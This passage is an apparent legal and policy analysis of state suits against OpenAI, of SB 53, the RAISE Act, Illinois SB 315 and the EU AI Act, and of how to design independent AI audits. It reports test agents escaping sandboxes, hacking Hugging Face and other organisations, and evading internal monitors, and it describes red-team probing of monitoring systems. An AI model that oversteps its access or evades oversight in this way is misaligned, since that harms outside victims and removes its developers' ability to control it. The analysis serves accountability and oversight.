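The agreement sets no technical standard for sandboxes or monitoring, so the attack on Hugging Face didn't automatically breach it. California accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety, which is close to accusing it of breaking the mission-only rule. But that rule governs the board and the safety committee, and staff seem to have made most of the known decisions before the attack. The state would need board minutes or testimony showing that directors had considered profits to prove a breach.

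Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee's members are part-time directors and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Critics had already warned that the business could end up in control, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more optimistic, saying the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. The committee has formal power to halt a release, but it can't act on escapes that nobody reports to it.

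OpenAI can't use the agreement as a defense. Its terms don't determine either side's rights in other litigation, and the attorney general accepted the restructuring on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate. If the state found that OpenAI had given it false information in 2025, it could argue that it relied on that information when it consented, which would threaten OpenAI much more than a $2,500 penalty.

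### What the states have to prove

Florida should find it easy to show that the safety claim mattered, because parents care whether a chatbot is safe for their children. Proving that a claim as vague as "safe" was false will be harder. California has better evidence that the claim it challenges was false, but it will find it harder to show that customers cared about sandboxes.

California could answer that businesses trust OpenAI with their data and want to know that its systems are under control. Hugging Face and other victims had a stronger interest in OpenAI's sandboxes, but they were harmed as bystanders, not as misled customers. The nuisance claim helps here because it protects people whether or not they bought anything. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes the same point when it objects to the public bearing the consequences of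 OpenAI's experiments.

But to prove a nuisance, California has to show serious harm or a serious threat of it. Hugging Face said the intruders reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and reported no impact on its other customer-facing models and data. So the state will have to rely heavily on the other incidents and on what more capable agents might do next. OpenAI can argue that it must test dangerous models to learn how dangerous they are, but California isn't asking it to stop testing. The court should therefore weigh the harm against the benefit of testing without working monitors, which is probably just some saved time and money.

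OpenAI may also argue that nobody could have predicted an "unprecedented" attack. The state answers that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and had seen its agents misbehave for weeks. The agents did use a previously unknown software flaw, but OpenAI didn't need to predict that flaw to know that it should watch a model it was testing for hacking ability.

Causation will be harder to prove in the ChatGPT cases. OpenAI can argue that a gunman or a suicidal teenager made his own decision and might have found the same information elsewhere. Florida's negligence claims require proof that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, but a state can usually get an injunction against deceptive advertising without proving that the advertising led to anyone's death. OpenAI may also argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes. That argument would not help it much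 in California, where the dispute is about OpenAI's own statements and how it ran its tests.

By mid-November no court had ruled on California's claims, and Reuters still listed the eight states' suits among those OpenAI was facing. On 22 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

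### Does it matter that other laboratories have the same problem?

OpenAI's main public reply to California is that the suit appears to single it out over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The problem is common. According to Not For Private Gain, models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after those companies accidentally left them outside a sandbox. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models.

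This helps OpenAI most against the nuisance claim. If no developer knows how to contain such agents reliably, a court may be reluctant to call OpenAI's testing unreasonable. But a whole industry can be careless, and OpenAI could have run its existing monitors without a scientific breakthrough.

This defense helps much less against the charge of deception, because if every laboratory knew that sandboxes leak, then OpenAI knew too and had less excuse for assuring the public that its own were secure. A developer can avoid this problem by describing its sandbox's limits accurately.

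The objection that California is treating OpenAI unfairly is also weak so far. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. OpenAI's attack was arguably the most serious of the known incidents, so a state with limited staff can reasonably start there, although its argument would be more convincing if it later applied the same standard to other developers.

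### The federal inquiry

The FTC's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic covered their marketing as well as their safety incidents. This suggests the agency is considering whether the companies deceived customers, not only whether their security was poor. But a subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders don't know which statements it doubts or whether it will sue.

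### Incident reports as evidence

Much of California's evidence comes from OpenAI, including the number of incidents and the admission about its monitors. The Associated Press reports that the state also cites a research report, published in November, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

Courts generally let a party use its opponent's own statements as evidence. California law doesn't let a plaintiff use a company's repairs to prove that it had been negligent, because that could discourage companies from fixing things. But the law doesn't clearly protect the report explaining what went wrong.

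A lawyer advising another developer might therefore recommend publishing less. The use of the November research report is the most worrying example, because the report describes a problem that affects the whole industry. If developers expect a state to quote such findings in a lawsuit, they may not publish them, and other laboratories will then take longer to learn about the danger.

But hiding an incident is also risky, because the company may have to explain both the incident and the concealment. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI did. According to Reuters, AI companies often revealed other escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

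California is also using OpenAI's incomplete disclosure against it, since the company had published only 27 of its 80 incidents. The gap is harder to defend because OpenAI promised on 16 September to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". There may be innocent explanations. For example, OpenAI may still have been investigating some incidents, or may have grouped several into one public report. If so, it could publish a list showing how it classified each incident.

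If California seeks the same penalty for an incident OpenAI disclosed promptly as for one it concealed, other developers will see little benefit in disclosure. An attorney general could prevent this by announcing in advance that a prompt and complete report will reduce the penalty.

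## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California sued OpenAI under general laws that long predate AI, but since January 2026 it has also had a law written for frontier developers. That law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each developer decides most of what its framework promises, but it breaks the law if it doesn't keep those promises or misleads people about whether it has kept them.

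These laws make a broken promise easier to punish. Under SB 53, a regulator can simply show that a developer didn't do what it promised, without having to show, as deception law requires, that the claim mattered to customers, who seldom read safety frameworks. Legislators also don't have to choose which tests a developer should run, which would be hard when experts disagree and models change every few months.

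### Who SB 53 covers

The law applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the full text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

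Only large developers need a framework. A company that trains a model on this scale but earns less has to publish only basic information, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It also mustn't mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. The state might still be able to sue a smaller company under the Unfair Competition Law.

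The framework has to cover only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The complaints that Florida and the eight states have made about ChatGPT therefore fall almost entirely outside SB 53. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred teenagers to harm themselves in a hundred conversations, a court would probably treat these as separate incidents, none of them catastrophic under this definition.

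### What a developer has to publish

A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025), the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A promise to consult outside experts "where appropriate" would probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessors.

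SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and still comply with the law if it explained why. The rule makes it harder to weaken a commitment silently, but for up to 30 days the public may be reading promises that the developer has abandoned.

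A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card that contains this information is enough. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card in 2025. A large developer that released a model above the computing threshold without such a report today would be breaking the law.

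A developer also can't avoid the report by deciding that a model isn't a frontier model, the reason OpenAI gave for not publishing one for GPT-4.1, because the law now sets the threshold. But outsiders rarely know how much computing power went into a model. The developer also keeps some of its old discretion over updated models, because its own framework explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

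Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later use it to check whether the developer had removed a real secret or an embarrassing test result.

The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for these models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to make the assessments public.

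### Misleading statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they have implemented or followed their framework. The ban covers statements outside advertising, so a false statement in a technical report could violate it even if no customer read the report.

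The ban exempts a statement if the developer both made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it under the circumstances. Suppose a safety director wrongly announces that her team has finished every required test. The exception probably protects the company if she relied on a detailed internal report that turned out to be wrong, but probably not if she sincerely believed the tests were finished and never asked the team. The FTC's test for deception has no such exception, so SB 53 excuses some statements that the FTC could punish, though it also covers some that the FTC would struggle to challenge.

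The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a safeguard as a result has still failed to comply with it.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. According to the committee's analysis, legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and added the good-faith exception to meet opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

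California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, so supporters had good reason to accept a narrower one. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks the veto was a mistake.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with detailed safety plans from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. It too applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

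The two laws differ more in who supervises developers. New York is creating an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services. The law firm Alston & Bird reads the RAISE Act as directing the department to write rules and set standards for the safety and transparency of frontier models, and to charge fees. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* describes an office with a narrower role, evaluating developers and promoting transparency. If Alston & Bird is right, New York could write rules that make vague plans more specific, for example by requiring developers to name the test they use for each danger threshold. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power.

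The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that an earlier version of the act gave executive agencies too much authority and the legislature too little. An agency with a broad mandate could demand expensive paperwork that makes nobody safer, but the legislature would struggle to update technical requirements each time developers found a better test. If it wants those requirements to be specific, it will have to delegate some of this work.

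On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to lead enforcement of the act. The unit will also provide technical expertise for investigations across her office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Lawyers will often need technical help to judge whether a test supports the developer's conclusion, though not to check whether the developer published the result.

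Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, with the country's first requirement for outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Crowell & Moring believes that the three states' laws together have created a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers. Keeping a separate framework for each state would be cumbersome for a developer, so the strictest state on each point may set the rule for all three.

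The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and hacking, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories agree to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office both the framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

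| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a risk report with each new model | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
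| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Test models and reduce systemic risks | Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

A developer that follows a weak framework complies with that part of SB 53. In Europe, it must still assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission could find a framework inadequate even if the developer had followed it fully. Signing the code makes it easier for a developer to show that it complies with this duty, but doesn't remove the duty. However, the public gets less information under the European system, because the detailed documents go to the AI Office and signatories have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

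Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers that don't comply with its requests for documents and information. A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules. If a developer answered the Commission as California alleges OpenAI answered the state's subpoena, the Commission could fine it for the answer alone. The Commission doesn't have to announce a request, so outsiders may not hear of one unless it leads to a published decision or the developer mentions it.

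### The first accusation under SB 53

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project says the model lacked safeguards OpenAI had promised. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating the model as high-risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

The two sides disagree about what the rating required. OpenAI says its framework calls for the disputed safeguards only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It included this clarification in the system card. OpenAI also said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in the company's tests and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety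 law*).

The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the newer model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI has admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Its handling of uncertainty looks inconsistent, because it assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability without definitive evidence but didn't do the same for autonomy. In OpenAI's favour, it released the model with safeguards. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that these included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

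If the state took the case to court, the good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's public statements that it had complied. The court would still have to decide whether OpenAI had followed the framework, and therefore what the disputed sentence meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach would make sense here. Otherwise, developers could protect themselves by writing unclear frameworks and later choosing the reading that suits them.

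OpenAI said it was confident it complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) later mentioned that the office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, but didn't announce a finding about GPT-5.3-Codex.

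State officials said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory incident report, according to Pho. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that developers are still training or evaluating, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident covers only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise that organisation's confidential information, so it would exclude an agent that damaged OpenAI's own servers. However, OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls.

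SB 53 may already cover some of this conduct. It requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI's SB 53 framework mostly covers external deployment. If it covers internal use too briefly, the attorney general could argue that the framework itself doesn't comply, without having to prove that OpenAI broke any promise in it.

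### Can a developer comply by promising less?

A law that punishes developers only for breaking their promises can be harder on the more careful developer. Suppose one developer promises to run twenty specific tests before each release and runs nineteen, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs three. The first has broken its framework, and the second probably hasn't. The first developer therefore has a reason to promise less next time. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash, some companies similarly respond to penalties by disclosing less.

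A developer can also keep two documents, an ambitious one for the public and a modest one for the attorney general, and OpenAI's two frameworks could work this way. But OpenAI could violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it falsely told the public that it had followed the more ambitious Preparedness Framework, because the ban isn't limited to statements about the official framework.

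Defenders of SB 53 can reply that even a vague framework is better than none. Six companies signed the Seoul commitments, never published a framework and faced no legal penalty, but a large frontier developer that did the same in California would be breaking the law. Public frameworks also let critics compare developers and notice when one weakens its promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said the law requires little more than that a company adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. This is a criticism of the law, but it also explains the law's appeal, because a developer has little excuse for breaking rules it was free to write itself.

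This reply is convincing about companies that would otherwise publish nothing, but less so about companies that already had detailed frameworks, because a company can still weaken its commitments when the public can see the change.

A bigger problem is that SB 53 provides for no routine inspection. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener presented the bill as building on a "trust, but verify" approach. But under the final law, developers write the summaries they send to the Office of Emergency Services, and nobody has to compare them with the test records.

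The state has some ways to detect violations, since SB 53 protects employees who report them and the attorney general can investigate. A published framework should also make an investigation faster, because the attorney general can pick one promised test and ask for its date and results. But someone has to suspect a violation first, and a skipped test may leave no visible sign.

The penalties are also small. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Defenders can reply that penalties for multiple violations add up and that a developer could lose far more in contracts if a court found it dishonest, but no court has yet made such a finding against a large developer.

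SB 53 also provides only for a fine, not an injunction, when a developer breaks its framework. That may help explain why California turned to the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance against OpenAI. If the attorney general used a violation of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, the state could also ask for an injunction. SB 53 would then matter more for the specific duties it sets than for its fines.

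### Free speech, trade secrets and federal override

In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law that requires companies to reveal what data they used to train their models. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The same argument would be weaker against SB 53, because that law lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

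A free-speech challenge could be more serious. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, although courts usually let it require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product. Part of a California law made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on contested subjects.

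A developer could argue that deciding when a model poses a catastrophic risk is also a contested opinion. California could answer that SB 53 requires a company to describe its own procedures and lets it decide how dangerous to call its models. The state's argument seems stronger for test results, which are facts about a product, than for danger thresholds, which are more debatable. The ban on misleading statements looks easier to defend, since the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, but a developer might deny that a technical framework is commercial speech. SB 53 is easy to satisfy because it prescribes no standards, but this should also help the state in court, since a law is easier to challenge as compelled speech the more it dictates what a framework must say.

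The federal government has also opposed state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national system and told the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws through an AI Litigation Task Force. Early in 2026, ML Strategies, a consulting firm, had seen no public sign of enforcement action by the task force. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that by May, xAI and the Justice Department had both sued Colorado, alleging that its AI law was unconstitutional. That law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so a federal victory wouldn't necessarily affect SB 53.

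An executive order can't repeal a state law, so to override SB 53 the federal government needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation that conflicts with it, or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California's attorney general opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, but in September 2026 he joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general in urging Congress to regulate the largest models itself.

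Crowell & Moring wrote in late November that concern about AI had helped produce historic congressional majorities that promise federal legislation. Such a law could strengthen the state rules with inspections and larger fines, or replace them with something weaker. Trump has so far preferred voluntary standards. In September he signed an accord with six companies that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If Congress replaced the state laws with that accord, a developer could again break its own safety framework without facing a penalty specifically for doing so.

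## Independent audits and who pays the auditor

An audit is an outside check of a developer's practices or systems against a stated standard, ending in a reported finding. An auditor could compare a developer's reports with its test records, which SB 53 doesn't require anyone to do. But the developer usually chooses the auditor and decides what the auditor can see, and often pays for the audit. A careless developer may therefore be able to buy a favourable report for less than fixing its systems would cost.

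### The steps of an audit

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors its AI agents whenever it tests their hacking ability, and it hires an auditor to confirm this.

The auditor first needs a specific standard to check the company against, such as a requirement that software monitors every test as it runs and that a person can stop any test within five minutes. "Appropriate monitoring" is too vague, because an auditor could pass almost any company on it. A developer that writes its own framework can therefore weaken an audit before it begins by keeping the standards vague.

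The developer and the auditor then agree on the scope. An audit can be accurate about what it covered and still mislead people about the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. An auditor who examined only a company's public chatbot would miss an internal research model with fewer safeguards, like the one OpenAI was testing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even a thorough audit of the chatbot goes out of date when the company gives the chatbot a new tool or loosens a filter. And good security around the chatbot doesn't help much if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected training server.

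Access determines what the auditor can verify. A written description of the monitoring system shows only that somebody designed it. The auditor needs logs to see whether it ran, and interviews to learn whether anyone read the alerts. If the developer picks which logs to hand over, it can leave out the days that reflect badly on it, so the auditor should choose the dates. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

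The auditor should also run its own tests, for example by staging a harmless escape attempt and timing the response. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. They would probably have missed these by only reading OpenAI's documents. A test is much less useful if the developer knows about it in advance or the model can recognise it as a test.

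An audit finding can be true but uninformative. An auditor could write "We found no evidence of unmonitored tests" after checking 500 tests or only two. Readers can interpret the finding only if the auditor also reports how long it worked, what it saw and which claims it took on trust.

The developer can also commission several audits and publish only the best report. If it hires three auditors and each independently has a 50% chance of passing it, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one pass. Requiring the developer to announce each audit before it starts would prevent this.

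Somebody has to check that the developer fixed the problems the audit found. Brundage and colleagues also want a pass to expire automatically when the system changes enough to undermine the audit's conclusions. Otherwise a developer could keep advertising a pass for a model it has since replaced.

### What a pass tells a buyer

In an invented example, 50 of 100 developers comply with a safety standard, and all 50 pass their audits. The value of a pass then depends on how many of the other 50 the auditor catches.

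| | Auditor catches 80% | Auditor catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that comply and pass | 50 | 50 |
| Developers that fall short and pass | 10 | 45 |
| Developers that fall short and fail | 40 | 5 |
| Chance that a developer with a pass complies | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% | 50 ÷ 95 = 53% |

A buyer who knew nothing about a developer would put its chance of complying at 50%. A pass from the weak auditor raises that estimate by only three percentage points, although the certificate may look the same as the strong auditor's.

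The weak auditor's 95% pass rate isn't enough to show a buyer that it is weak, because an auditor with good clients would also pass most of them. If 90 of the 100 developers complied, a developer that passed the weak auditor's audit would have a 91% chance of being compliant, compared with 90% before the audit. To judge the auditor, the buyer needs to know how often it catches companies that fall short, and somebody has to repeat some of the auditor's work to find out.

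### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists measured this in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state that has required factories with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits since 1996. Each factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

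Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes:

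- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

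Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors had reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories, while the colleges found readings in that range at 19%. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up readings that complied without looking suspiciously low.

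The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less common. The table covers all the pollutants the researchers compared. The last two rows are calculated from the rows above, assuming that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
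| Violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as compliant really complied | 66% | 92% |

The old audits were somewhat informative, since a compliant report raised the likelihood of actual compliance from about 56% to 66%. But the regulator considered them too unreliable to act on and reviewed most of them only as a formality.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. This is good evidence that the improvement came from changing the incentives, not from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

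About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system raised that group's average, and limiting the effect of their readings cuts the overall estimate from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14.

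The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest factories, many of which still exceeded the limit. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had never acted on them.

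The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and backchecks alone wouldn't stop auditors from seeking a reputation for leniency if factories could still choose them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers didn't randomise their timing.

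AI audits can be easier to repeat than pollution audits. A developer can store an exact copy of the tested model, so a second team could repeat the test under nearly identical conditions, whereas backcheckers in Gujarat had to measure the factory's smoke on another day. However, the results of an AI audit can be harder to judge. The law in Gujarat set a numerical limit for each pollutant, but two teams can agree that a model refuses 97% of dangerous requests and still disagree about whether that is safe.

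### How much the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor at the lowest level mostly queries the model and trusts the company's statements, while one at the highest level tries to detect whether the company is actively deceiving it. The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
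|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, plus some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
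| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

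To check the developer's claim that it monitors every hacking test, an AAL-1 auditor could read the monitoring policy and interview the manager responsible. An AAL-2 auditor could pick 50 tests from the company's list and look for their monitoring records. But if staff had left an unmonitored test off the list, the auditor would probably need AAL-3 access to notice.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, and could benefit from more auditing. Brundage and colleagues are nevertheless candid about what each level would miss, and their account makes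 AAL-1 look quite weak.

Most outside evaluators had even less access at the end of 2025. They could usually only query a model as any customer could, and companies sometimes didn't name them in system cards. Evaluators also rarely assessed how a company made its safety decisions.

Cost is a poor reason for the largest companies to avoid an audit. The hypothetical developer with a turnover of $40 billion would take in enough to cover a $4 million audit in less than an hour. Staff time and the risk of leaks probably matter more to it than the fee.

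### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit covers compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act also sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

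The audit should make it more likely that someone notices when a developer breaks the safety framework the act requires. But an audit against a vague framework will still be easy to pass, so buyers will have to read the framework along with the audit.

In Illinois, too, the developer hires its own auditor. The act has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Gujarat also had rules on competence, but auditors still invented data while factories chose and paid them. Illinois auditors may behave better because their reports will be more public and they may have more valuable reputations to lose. But Illinois would know much more about their honesty if it paid another team to repeat a sample of their work.

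Employees could help expose a bad audit. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report problems, update them monthly and send summaries to directors every quarter. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so a customer who relied on a false audit couldn't sue under it.

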